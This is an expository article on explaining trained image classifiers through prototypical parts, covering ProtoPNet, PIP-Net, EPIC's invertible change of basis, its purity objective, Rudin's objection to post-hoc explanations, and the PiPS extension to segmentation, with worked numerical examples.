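# Explaining trained neural networks after training through prototypical parts

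## Trained classifiers and the idea of prototypical parts

An image classifier is a program that scores a photograph for each category on a fixed list, such as species of bird. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn millions of internal numbers from labelled images. A person cannot tell directly from those numbers why one photograph scored high for "blue jay" and another did not. Post-hoc explanation methods analyse a trained network without changing its predictions. With built-in methods, the classifier itself is designed so that a person can follow its calculation. One family of built-in methods classifies an image by comparing it with prototypical parts, which are recurring pieces of the input such as a beak or a wheel. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to use prototypical parts to explain networks that were trained in the ordinary way.

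### From a photograph to a class score

ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network, a type that slides small learned filters across an image. The backbone, by far the largest part of the network, turns the image into a feature map Z, which is a grid of H by W positions with D numbers at each. For a photograph of a bird that is 224 pixels on each side, the grid is 7 by 7 and D is 2,048. The D numbers at position (h, w) form the location vector Z[h,w], which encodes the matching region of the photograph along with context from the rest of it. A channel is the set of values that one of the D coordinates takes across all positions. Vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches, can produce a feature map of the same form.

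What remains is the classification head, and it is simple. It averages Z over all positions, which leaves a single vector v of D numbers. Then it applies a table of weights A, with one row per class and one column per channel:

logit of class c = A[c,1]·v[1] + A[c,2]·v[2] + … + A[c,D]·v[D]

The logit is the raw class score, and a final function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. (Many networks also add a constant per class, which makes no difference to what follows.)

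Both steps are linear, so their order does not matter. A logit is therefore a sum of H × W × D terms, A[c,k]·Z[h,w,k]/(HW), one for each pairing of a position with a channel. Suppose a feature map has two positions, with location vectors (3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and the class has weights (2, 1, −1). The positions score 7 and 0, which average to a logit of 3.5. Adding by channel gives 4, 0.5 and −1, which sum to the same logit. Adding by position shows where the evidence lies in the image, while adding by channel shows what the evidence consists of, provided that someone can interpret the channels.

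Research in this area often uses two image datasets. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, with the positions of body parts marked. The standard version of ImageNet covers 1,000 categories as varied as hens, picket fences and half-tracks.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The best-known post-hoc explanations combine the channels at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes how strongly a class's logit responds to small changes in each channel, and averages this sensitivity over positions to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the resulting map to cover the photograph as a coloured overlay. For a network with the head just described, the weights are the class's row of A, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM also works on networks with more complicated heads and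 needs no retraining.

The map combines the D terms at each position into one number, so a bright spot over a bird's head would look the same whether it came from channels that respond to a crest, a dark eye stripe or the colour blue. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this problem. On a photograph that the network labelled "tiger cat", their map located the cat easily but didn't show why the network had picked that label. They multiplied the map by a second, finer visualisation, which brought out the stripes and pointy ears. This helps, but the viewer still has to guess that the stripes are the reason, because no separate term in the explanation corresponds to "stripes".

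*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) describes the gap as one between "where" and "what". A heatmap can mark the area of one photograph that counted towards the species Scott Oriole, but it does not show which visual features count towards that species in general. Heatmaps can still reveal that a classifier relies on the background, and the fused version of Grad-CAM helped untrained participants tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions.

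### "This looks like that"

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) builds the "what" into the network itself. Its design, ProtoPNet, appeared at a conference in 2019 and became the template for most later work on prototypical parts. ProtoPNet keeps a convolutional backbone but replaces the averaging step with a comparison. It stores ten prototypes per class, each a vector of D numbers like a location vector. For a new image, it measures the distance from every prototype to every location vector, converts the distances into similarity scores, and keeps only the highest score for each prototype. A linear layer then weights and adds these scores. In the paper's example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a prototypical head with a similarity of 6.499 and its wing matched a prototypical wing with a similarity of 4.392, and both contributed to the score for the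 species.

Training has three stages. The first trains the backbone and the prototypes together, with penalties that pull each training image towards a prototype of its own class and away from those of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest location vector from a training image of the same class, so that a real image patch can illustrate it. The third fits the linear layer with everything else fixed.

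Chen and colleagues did this because they objected to the simpler approach of taking an ordinary network and using as a prototype the patches that most excite one of its filters. They argued that such a prototype plays no part in the network's calculation, so an explanation built on it need not be faithful, meaning it need not match what the network computes. Anyone proposing a post-hoc method that offers prototypical parts has to answer this objection.

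Building the prototype comparison into the network does not guarantee an accurate visualization either. ProtoPNet draws a box around the top 5% of a similarity map stretched to the size of the image, but Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, pointed out that in most of the backbones then in use, each location vector depends on the entire image. The network does use the prototype in its calculation, but the box may misrepresent which pixels produced the similarity score. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, examined 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Of the 26 that gave explicit part- or case-based explanations, only four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

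*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) dropped the separate prototype vectors and made each channel a prototype. At every position, the network applies a softmax across the D channels, so the D values sum to one and the patch should belong to a single channel. A channel's presence score is its highest value anywhere in the image. Each class score is a weighted sum of these presence scores, with non-negative weights that are mostly zero, which the paper compares to a scoring sheet. If none of the prototypical parts is found in the image, all scores stay near zero and the network can abstain.

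The softmax alone would not make channels meaningful, so training also rewards the network for assigning matching patches in two altered versions of the same image to the same channel, and another penalty keeps every channel in use. Nauta and colleagues then checked the ten strongest patches of each channel against the part marks in CUB-200-2011. With a ResNet backbone, on average 65% of a prototype's patches in test images contained the same body part, compared with 46% for ProtoPNet. With ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, the average rose to 93%. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), however, describes some PIP-Net channels that combine throat and head regions of different colours.

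### What built-in networks cost

These designs cannot explain a classifier that is already in use; someone has to train a replacement. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models and found that training takes several steps and often involves many hyperparameters (settings that people must tune by hand). It can also be less stable than ordinary training, and different runs on the same data can produce different prototypes. The trained network often runs more slowly than a conventional one.

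Accuracy often falls too, though not always. On cropped bird photographs, Chen and colleagues measured 79.2% for ProtoPNet on a ResNet-34 backbone against 82.3% for the plain network. On VGG-19, an older backbone, ProtoPNet did better than the plain network, at 78.0% against 75.1%. PIP-Net reached 85% on a set of 158 ImageNet classes, where a plain ConvNeXt reached 91%. More recently, *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results on CUB-200-2011. ProtoPool, a descendant of ProtoPNet, slightly beats a plain ResNet-50 (85.5% against 84.5%), while PIP-Net on ConvNeXt-Tiny falls about four points short of the plain version. A prototype layer seems more likely to match or improve on the plain network's accuracy when the backbone is weak.

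Scaling to larger datasets is the harder problem. Most of these networks were developed on fine-grained tasks, which involve many similar categories, such as birds or car models. Tan and colleagues ran the released code of four of them on ImageNet, using a ResNet-34 that scores 75.1% by itself. ProtoPNet fell to 65.5% and a variant with deformable prototypes to 63.4%. The other two, TesNet and ProtoPool, ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card even when processing one image at a time. Tan and colleagues changed little besides the number of classes and prototypes, so careful tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy. Janusz and colleagues later listed ten prototype models and credited only three, including their own, with generalising to ImageNet. All three leave the backbone unchanged.

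### Why the raw channels will not do

PIP-Net treats channels as prototypes, and the simplest way to do the same with an ordinary network would be to pick the channels that add most to the logit and show the training images that activate them most strongly. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *EPIC* on an unmodified ResNet-18 with a photograph of a blue jay, and the images for each channel looked like a random assortment. The paper also illustrates the likely cause, which is that many other channels have values of comparable size at the position where a chosen channel peaks. A patch meant to illustrate one channel would therefore illustrate many others about as well.

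Ordinary training gives little reason to expect a part to have its own channel. It rewards correct logits, and a linear layer can detect a red crest from the joint pattern of fifty channels as easily as from one. PIP-Net's extra training encourages the network to give such a part its own channel. The number of channels is also a limit. Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIDE* that some current transformers have only 768 channels, fewer than ImageNet has classes, so a channel often cannot serve one class alone.

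Some measurements support the claim that the evidence spreads widely. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, counted the channels needed to cover 95% of the absolute contributions to a class's logit for each test photograph in CUB-200-2011. An ordinary ResNet-34 needed far more channels than a version with a head trained to concentrate the evidence. This is suggestive rather than decisive, because a bird may have many features that matter, each with its own channel, and the count would then be high without any mixing. The evidence for mixing within a channel comes mainly from pictures such as the blue jay's.

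Researchers have worked around the problem in three ways, each using factors (directions or vectors in feature space) in place of the raw channels. Borycki and colleagues rewrite every location vector in a new basis and adjust A so that the logits stay the same. Tan and colleagues leave the feature map unchanged and split each class's row of A into a few vectors, one for each supposed part. Struski and colleagues freeze the backbone and train a new head on it, which changes the predictions and makes their method only nearly post-hoc.

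Changing the basis and splitting the weights partly address the objection from 2018, because the factors take part in a calculation that produces the network's own logit. But many different sets of factors add up to the same logit, so an unchanged output cannot show that the network uses these particular factors.

At a conference in July 2024, Tan and colleagues claimed the first post-hoc part-prototype network and reported ImageNet results. In a preprint that September, Struski and colleagues claimed the first prototype-like interpretations for any pretrained network and the first use of the full ImageNet by a prototypical network. In May 2025, Borycki and colleagues claimed the first use of prototypes in a post-hoc method. Neither of the later papers cites Tan and colleagues, who by date have the better claim to both post-hoc prototypical parts and ImageNet. The later claims hold in a narrower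 form. Tan's prototypes each belong to one class. Of the three groups, Struski's was the first to turn the channels of a frozen network into prototypes shared by all classes, and Borycki's was the first to do so without changing any logits.

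## Rewriting the last layer without changing the output

EPIC, the method of Borycki and colleagues, adds a single D×D matrix U to a trained network and multiplies every location vector by it, so Z[h,w] becomes UZ[h,w]. This is a change of basis in which each new channel is a weighted sum of the old channels, with the weights in one row of U. To keep the output unchanged, EPIC replaces the head's weight table A with AU⁻¹, where U⁻¹ is the inverse of U. The backbone and A stay frozen, and training adjusts only U.

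### Why the logits stay the same

Let v be the average of the original location vectors. After the change of basis, the head averages the vectors UZ[h,w] instead. Multiplying vectors by a matrix and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first, so the new average is Uv:

(1/HW) Σ UZ[h,w] = U · (1/HW) Σ Z[h,w] = Uv

The new weights then cancel U:

(AU⁻¹)(Uv) = A(U⁻¹U)v = Av

Av is the original list of logits, so every class score stays the same on every image. The proof requires only that U is invertible and that the head averages and then applies a linear layer, so it would also hold for an untrained network with random weights.

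U⁻¹ and U also cancel at each position, because (AU⁻¹)(UZ[h,w]) = AZ[h,w]. A map of how much each position adds to a logit therefore stays the same. EPIC changes only how each position's score is divided among the channels.

An earlier paper, *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020), takes a similar approach but translates a network's internal representation with a second, invertible network instead of a matrix. There too, invertibility guarantees that the translation does not affect the original model's performance.

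### One logit, three splits

Suppose a feature map has two positions and two channels, with location vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), and a class has weights (2, 1). The average vector is (3.5, 3.5), so the logit is 10.5. The two original channels contribute 7 and 3.5 to it.

Let U be the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The vector (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. The other vector, (4, 3), becomes (4.8, −1.4). The new average is (4.9, −0.7) and the new weights are (2, −1), so the two components contribute 9.8 and 0.7 to the logit.

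U doesn't have to be a rotation. For example, the matrix with rows (−3/7, 4/7) and (4/7, −3/7) sends the two location vectors to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the weights become (10, 11), so the logit is 5 + 5.5 = 10.5.

| Channels | Location vectors | Average | Class weights | Contributions to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (2, 1) | 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 |
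| Rotated | (5, 0) and (4.8, −1.4) | (4.9, −0.7) | (2, −1) | 9.8 + 0.7 = 10.5 |
| Invertible | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (10, 11) | 5 + 5.5 = 10.5 |

The first channel gets two thirds of the credit in the original basis, 93% after the rotation, and slightly less than half under the last matrix. All three splits are arithmetically correct. Under the last matrix, each new channel is active at only one position, so splitting the logit by channel gives the same numbers as splitting it by position.

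### Rotations and freer changes of basis

Borycki and colleagues either restrict U to orthogonal matrices or allow any invertible matrix. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length and angle, so it can only rotate or mirror the feature space. Its inverse is its transpose, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Orthogonal matrices are difficult to train because training makes small changes to a matrix's entries, and an arbitrary small change to a rotation almost never produces another rotation.

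Struski and colleagues, two of whom also worked on EPIC, get around this in *InfoDisent* with the formula U = exp(W − Wᵀ). Here W can be any square matrix, so training can change its entries freely. The difference S = W − Wᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses every sign (Sᵀ = −S). The exponential of a matrix is the series

exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Transposing the series term by term gives exp(S)ᵀ = exp(−S). Multiplying exp(−S) by exp(S) gives I, just as e⁻ˣ times eˣ gives 1 for ordinary numbers. Hence UᵀU = I, which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix. With two channels, a W that has 0.927 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere produces the rotation in the example, a turn of about 53 degrees. Setting W to zero gives U = I and leaves the network as it was.

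Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio (2019) explain in *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* that the formula can produce every rotation. It also works with standard training algorithms. It cannot produce mirroring matrices, but this does not limit the explanations, because swapping two rows of a mirroring matrix turns it into a rotation and changes only the numbering of two channels.

A more serious restriction is that rotations preserve angles. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are about 16 degrees apart, so no rotation can place them on separate axes, which are 90 degrees apart. If one vector represented a beak and the other a wing, an orthogonal U could not give each its own channel. A general invertible matrix can, as the last row of the table shows.

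That freedom makes the factors harder to interpret. A row of U determines how strongly a location vector activates a new channel. The channel's class weight is the score that the original head would give to the matching column of U⁻¹ if that column were a location vector. The row and column are the same vector when U is a rotation, but for the invertible matrix in the example, the first row of U points along (−3, 4) and the first column of U⁻¹ along (3, 4), about 74 degrees apart.

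So the patch that activates a channel most strongly doesn't have to resemble the vector that set the channel's weight. For example, the original head would give a new location vector, (0, 4), a score of 4. Its activation on the first invertible channel is 2.3, more than twice that of (3, 4), and that channel adds 22.9 points to its score. The second channel then subtracts 18.9. With a rotation, no single channel could add more than 6.5 points for this vector.

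### How EPIC ranks the factors

EPIC shows only a few of a network's channels. For the predicted class c, it gives channel k the score

score of k = (AU⁻¹)[c,k] × ReLU(average of new channel k)

and lists the channels with the highest scores. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Borycki and colleagues apply it because they illustrate each channel with "positive prototypes", training images on which the channel has its highest values. A negative average would not match those images.

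In the worked example, ReLU changes nothing in the original and invertible bases. In the rotated basis, the second channel has an average of −0.7 and a weight of −1, so it adds 0.7 to the logit, but ReLU sets its score to zero. The listed contributions then sum to 9.8 instead of 10.5, although the missing 0.7 supports the class and is part of the network's logit.

An arbitrary sign can determine whether such evidence appears in the list. Reversing every sign in the second row of U would change the average to 0.7 and the weight to 1. The logit and the contribution would stay the same, but EPIC's score would rise from 0 to 0.7. EPIC chooses U to increase purity, the share of a location vector's length that lies in one channel, and purity is not directly connected to the sign of a class's weight.

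EPIC's scores can also add up to more than the logit. If both positions held the vector (0, 4), the logit would be 4, but in the invertible basis EPIC would score the first channel at 22.9 and the second at zero. ReLU removes the evidence against the class that had lowered the total.

None of this can happen in an unmodified ResNet, because its backbone ends by setting negative values to zero, but negative values can appear once U mixes the channels. EPIC averages each channel before applying ReLU, so it can also miss a channel that responds strongly to one small part. On a 7 by 7 grid, a channel with a value of 10 at the beak and −0.3 at the other 48 positions has a slightly negative average, so ReLU sets its score to zero. If the channel's weight is also negative, this hides positive evidence. An explanation could avoid most of these surprises by showing the signed contributions and the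 total of everything left out, but the published algorithm returns only the selected channels.

### Equal accuracy and the limits of the proof

The proof is exact, but a computed U may be only nearly orthogonal because computers round numbers and, as *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) notes, approximate the matrix exponential with finitely many terms. Borycki and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on ImageNet before and after the change. All five networks they tested kept their scores to the first decimal, including ResNet-50 at 80.8% and Swin-S, a vision transformer, at 83.7%.

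Equal accuracy before and after the rewrite is a check on the arithmetic. An untrained, random rotation should pass it equally well, so the result is not evidence that the new channels represent parts such as beaks or wheels. The check is also loose, because two networks can have equal accuracy while making different mistakes. Comparing the logits image by image would be stricter.

Borycki and colleagues state that EPIC works only for networks whose head consists of a pooling layer, which summarises each channel over all positions, and a single linear layer. The proof also requires the pooling to be an average. If the network in the example took each channel's highest value instead, the pooled values would be (4, 4) in the original basis, giving a logit of 12, and (5, 0) after the rotation, giving a logit of 10. *InfoDisent* also applies an orthogonal matrix to every location vector, but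 it pools by extreme values, so the output is not guaranteed to stay the same.

If the network had several layers after the average, multiplying the averaged vector by U⁻¹ before the first of them would still leave the output unchanged. But if a later layer applied ReLU or another non-linear step, the logit would no longer be a sum with one contribution from each factor.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), who also co-authored ProtoPNet, makes an influential argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc "explanations must be wrong". She treats an explanation as a second model that should replicate most of the first one's behaviour. A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user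 who cannot tell which ones has reason to distrust it in every case. She adds that anyone looking for faults now has two models to examine. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeats the warning that explanations of a black box can be misleading or false.

EPIC answers the main argument well because the rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so U cannot introduce a wrong prediction. The rewrite is exact but covers only the last step, and it leaves the backbone as opaque as before. Rudin's other conclusion, that a model with a completely faithful explanation would itself be interpretable, therefore does not follow here either. That conclusion depends on the explanation being a complete model that a person can understand.

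This answer applies to the whole rewritten network, but a user sees only a few channels, chosen with the help of ReLU, and some pictures meant to show what each channel responds to. What the user sees is therefore still an approximation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that this need not make an explanation useless, since scientists routinely learn from simplified models, provided that they know where the simplifications lie and test what follows from them. For EPIC, that would mean at least reporting how much of the logit the displayed channels leave out.

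Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue on more practical grounds that an imperfect explanation can still help people make decisions. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system and its heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the system alone. That comparison does not separate the heatmaps' contribution from the radiologists'. Even a clear benefit would not show that an explanation describes the network correctly, which is the point in dispute.

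Rudin's more damaging point for EPIC is that a model that behaves almost identically to a black box "might use completely different features". Her example is software that predicts whether a person will be arrested again. A black box might rely on age and criminal history, while an explanation model makes similar predictions from race, which correlates with both. Its explanation of the black box would then be false despite the close match. Even a perfect match does not remove this problem, because the three splits in the table belong to the same function but attribute its output to different things.

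EPIC has an advantage over the explanation model in that example because it brings in no outside information. Every new channel is a fixed combination of channels that the network computes. But the original head multiplies 3.5 by 2 and 3.5 by 1, and never computes the rotated values 4.9 and −0.7 as separate quantities. Correlation can also still mislead people who look at the pictures. If every woodpecker with a red crest in the training set sits on a tree trunk, a channel that responds to bark would come with pictures of red crests.

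Predictive tests do not settle the matter either. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into predictors and measures how much accuracy they lose. Its results lean against Rudin's preference for interpretable models. On a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable additive model scored 0.900. Predictors built from explanations of the black box came close to the black box's score. The paper acknowledges that an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons. For EPIC, the test would be uninformative if it used all the signed contributions, because they sum to the original logit for every invertible U.

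Rudin's own group preferred to change the network. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) argues that a direction in an ordinary network's feature space may mix concepts just as a single channel can. If the data form an elongated cloud, the directions towards two unrelated concepts can nearly coincide, as (3, 4) and (4, 3) do. Their method inserts a layer that centres the data and removes correlations between channels, then rotates the result so that images of a labelled concept, such as "airplane", score high on a chosen axis. They train the network further with this layer in place. A post-hoc method must work with the existing feature space. An invertible U can separate the two directions, but it could also separate any two vectors that do not lie on one line, whether or not they represent different parts.

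Interfering with the factors would give stronger evidence. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, did this with recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. They trained a matrix to gather what each of two tasks needs into its own group of new channels. Then they set one group to zero at every step, mapped the result back with the inverse matrix, and measured performance on both tasks. In networks that use the smooth tanh function, deleting individual units scored 0.00 for selective damage to one task. The score rose to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with an invertible matrix that could stretch the space only to a limited degree. As in EPIC, multiplying by the matrix and then by its inverse would have changed nothing on its own, so the evidence came entirely from the deletions.

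## How the new factors are chosen

Every invertible U leaves the logits unchanged, so the network's output gives no reason to prefer one over another. EPIC trains U to increase purity, while other methods train the same kind of matrix for different goals and get different factors.

### Purity

To measure the purity of channel k on an image, EPIC finds the position where the channel has its highest value and takes the location vector p at that position. Then

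purity = p_k / ‖p‖

where p_k is the value of p in channel k and ‖p‖ is the length of p, the square root of the sum of its squared values. A purity of 1 means that every other channel is zero there. If all 2,048 channels of a ResNet-50 had the same value at that position, the purity would be about 0.02.

In the two-channel example, the location vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. The first channel peaks at (4, 3) and the second at (3, 4), so each has a purity of 4/5 = 0.8. The rotation turns these vectors into (5, 0) and (4.8, −1.4). The first channel now peaks at (5, 0) and has a purity of 1, but the second channel's highest value is 0, so its purity is 0. Average purity therefore drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The invertible matrix in the example produces (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives both channels a purity of 1.

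Purity ignores the size of a vector, so (0.03, 0.04) scores the same as (3, 4). It also ignores the class weights, so a perfectly pure channel could add nothing to any logit.

### How EPIC trains the matrix

For each channel, EPIC finds the training images with the highest total activation, which is the sum of the channel's values over all positions. It then adjusts U to raise the channel's purity on those images. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that generates its own images, and writes that method's goal as a formula in which U minimises the negative of the average purity.

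Each adjustment of U changes the channels and therefore which images activate each channel most. Searching for these images again after every small step would be slow, so EPIC searches every two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the selected images) and stops after 20 epochs. The number of images per channel falls steadily from 100 to 5. For a ResNet-50, that means 204,800 image-channel pairs at the start and 10,240 at the end. On ImageNet, Borycki and colleagues needed up to 16 hours on a single graphics card for the larger networks.

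The shrinking number of images probably helps a channel represent something common to many images before training refines it on a few. But EPIC also usually shows five images for each channel, so the last epochs tune U on much the same pictures that users will see, which may account for some of the improvement in those pictures. Measuring purity on photographs not used in training would show how much of the improvement carries over to other images.

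EPIC selects images by a channel's total over all positions but scores their purity at a single position. On a 7 by 7 grid, a channel with a value of 1 at every position has a total of 49. If in another image the channel has a value of 20 at a bird's eye and zero elsewhere, its total is only 20, so EPIC would select the first image. There, the channel could be thoroughly mixed with others at the 48 positions that don't count toward purity. Selecting by the total makes sense because the classification head averages each channel, so the channel affects the logits most in the images with the highest totals. But the box that EPIC draws around the peak may account for only a small part of that effect.

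### What purity does not guarantee

Suppose D location vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let M be the matrix with these vectors as its columns, and let U = M⁻¹. Because M⁻¹M is the identity matrix, U turns the first vector into (1, 0, …, 0), the second into (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and so on, so each vector lies entirely in its own channel. This works for any such vectors, whatever their patches depict. They could come from a beak, a patch of sky and part of a fence post. The invertible matrix in the two-channel example is M⁻¹ for the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3).

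An invertible U can also raise a channel's purity just by rescaling the channel. If one row of U becomes 1,000 times larger, the new channel dominates almost every vector in which it is active, and its purity approaches 1. Its class weights become 1,000 times smaller, so the logits stay the same. The other channels lose purity wherever the enlarged channel is active, which makes rescaling less beneficial but does not rule it out. A rotation cannot rescale a channel this way because each of its rows has length 1.

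EPIC's training is harder to satisfy than the construction with M. EPIC measures purity at a channel's peak, so no other position in the image may have a higher value in that channel. It also uses several images per channel. A channel is perfectly pure on five images only if the five peak vectors are all multiples of the same column of U⁻¹, so the backbone must already encode the five patches in the same direction. High purity across several images therefore shows that the network encodes the patches similarly. The patches may still not show the same part, because the similarity could come from a shared texture or background, and EPIC can search the whole training set for five images that fit.

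### Why rotations are more restrictive

Under a rotation, two channels can both be perfectly pure only if their peak vectors are perpendicular. Since (3, 4) and (4, 3) are only about 16 degrees apart, the angles between them and two perpendicular axes must add up to at least 74 degrees. The average purity is highest when each angle is 37 degrees, which gives a purity of 0.8. The original axes are already at these angles, so no rotation can improve the average purity in the example.

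In a ResNet, the location vectors contain no negative numbers, which restricts rotations further. If a rotated channel has a purity of 1, the vector at its peak is a positive multiple of that channel's row in U, so the row cannot contain negative numbers either. *OPAL* (2026), which describes a built-in prototype network, proves that D perpendicular vectors of length 1 with no negative entries must be the original axes in some order. This is because two such vectors are perpendicular only if no coordinate is positive in both, so each of the D vectors can have only one positive coordinate. Therefore, only orthogonal matrices that renumber the original channels could make every channel of a ResNet perfectly pure. Renumbering does not improve those channels, and any other rotation leaves some mixing.

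How much this matters depends on how close to perpendicular the directions for different concepts are in real networks. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measured the similarity between these directions, where 0 means perpendicular. It was about 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained image encoders, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. This suggests that training brings the directions closer to perpendicular, but not all the way.

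Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, found something similar when they used labelled images to learn 660 concept directions in the 512-dimensional feature space of a ResNet-18. The average angle between two directions was 86 degrees, but this is weak evidence because random directions in a space with that many dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. The smallest angle, 45.5 degrees, is more informative, because a rotation could not give both concepts in that pair a pure channel.

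Doumanoglou and colleagues nevertheless argue for rotations. If "car" and "red" are independent but their directions are less than 90 degrees apart, some of what makes a patch count as a car will also make it count as red. An angle above 90 degrees might be better for concepts that exclude each other, but the researchers found that a large set of directions cannot all be much more than 90 degrees apart. They concede that the argument fails for concepts that occur together, such as a car and its door. Prototypical parts often occur together; for example, a patch that shows a crest also shows part of a head.

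### Sparse is not the same as meaningful

The same paper anticipated much of EPIC's approach. Doumanoglou and colleagues looked for a rotation in which each location vector strongly activates only a few of the new directions, a property known as sparsity. Unlike Borycki and colleagues, they then compared the directions with human labels, using a dataset in which people had outlined objects, parts, textures and colours. They gave each direction the label it matched best and measured how well the region that direction marked overlapped with the outlines.

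Sparsity alone was not enough, because the vectors can be made sparse by leaving many directions permanently inactive. Without a penalty for this, the new directions had a much lower total overlap score than the raw channels in both a ResNet-18 and a VGG16. Adding the penalty brought their total clearly above that of the raw channels.

EPIC has no such penalty, but it calculates purity separately for every channel on that channel's own images, so an inactive channel would lower the average. EPIC could still spread one part over several pure channels, and a user who saw three of them in an explanation might take them for three separate reasons. In Doumanoglou and colleagues' method, several directions often had the same label. When they counted distinct labels instead of total overlap, their method improved on the raw channels in the ResNet-18 but only about matched them in the VGG16.

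### PiPS and compact regions

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel instead of one class to the whole image. *PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) adapts EPIC's idea to this task. Many segmentation networks end with a linear layer that scores each position separately, without averaging. PiPS rotates the location vectors before this layer and adjusts the layer's weights to match, so the scores stay the same. Adamczyk and colleagues note that the method is harder to apply to networks with a non-linear final stage or with query-based decoders, a newer design.

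PiPS replaces purity with a measure of how compactly each channel's activity is distributed over the image. For each channel, it applies a softmax across positions, which turns the channel's N values into shares q₁, …, q_N that sum to one. It then calculates their entropy:

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_N ln q_N)

Entropy is close to zero if one position has nearly all of the total and reaches its maximum, ln N, if all positions have equal shares. Training minimises the average of the channels' entropies, weighted by each channel's largest absolute value. Without the weights, thousands of nearly inactive channels would influence U as much as the active ones.

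Adamczyk and colleagues call this a purity objective, but it measures something different from EPIC's purity. The table compares the two on an image with four positions and two channels.

| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Purity of channel 1 | PiPS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.39 |

In the second row, both channels peak at the same position. EPIC would count this as mixing, but the PiPS loss is as low as in the first row. In the third row, one channel is active everywhere and the other nowhere. Purity is perfect, but the PiPS loss is at its maximum. A channel that responded only to road surface would look like this in a picture of an empty road, so PiPS probably favours small details over large uniform areas.

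The PiPS loss favours dominance indirectly. Rotating the two channels in the second row by 45 degrees would combine them into a single peak of 7.07 and reduce the loss to 0.02, because a higher peak takes a larger share under the softmax. But the loss can also fall in ways that leave several channels active at the same position.

Training otherwise follows EPIC's schedule. It runs for 20 epochs, with images reselected every two epochs and the number per channel reduced from 100 to 5. PiPS selects the images with the highest ratio of peak size to entropy, so selection and training favor the same property, unlike in EPIC. Training took about an hour on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard dataset of everyday scenes.

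To explain why the network labelled a region "bus", PiPS looks for a channel's peak only inside that region. It draws a box around the peak and shows the boxed area beside patches from the training images. Restricting the search prevents the explanation of a bus from pointing at a pedestrian, but it also prevents the explanation from revealing that the network relied on the road around the bus. The network can rely on the road because each location vector also encodes context from the rest of the image.

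Two details of the selection step weaken the link between the pictures and the prediction. First, PiPS selects the patch where the channel's absolute value is largest, so it can show a patch where the channel is strongly negative beside training patches where it is strongly positive. Second, the published procedure chooses channels by activity alone, whereas EPIC multiplies activity by the class weight. A very active channel with a weight of zero for "bus" could therefore appear as a reason for "bus".

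### Accuracy of PiPS and the extension to point clouds

The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, then averages the results over classes. PiPS scores 85.70% on PASCAL VOC 2012, the same as its base model, DeepLabV3. The compared networks that have built-in prototypes, ProtoSeg and ScaleProtoSeg, score 71.98% and 71.80%.

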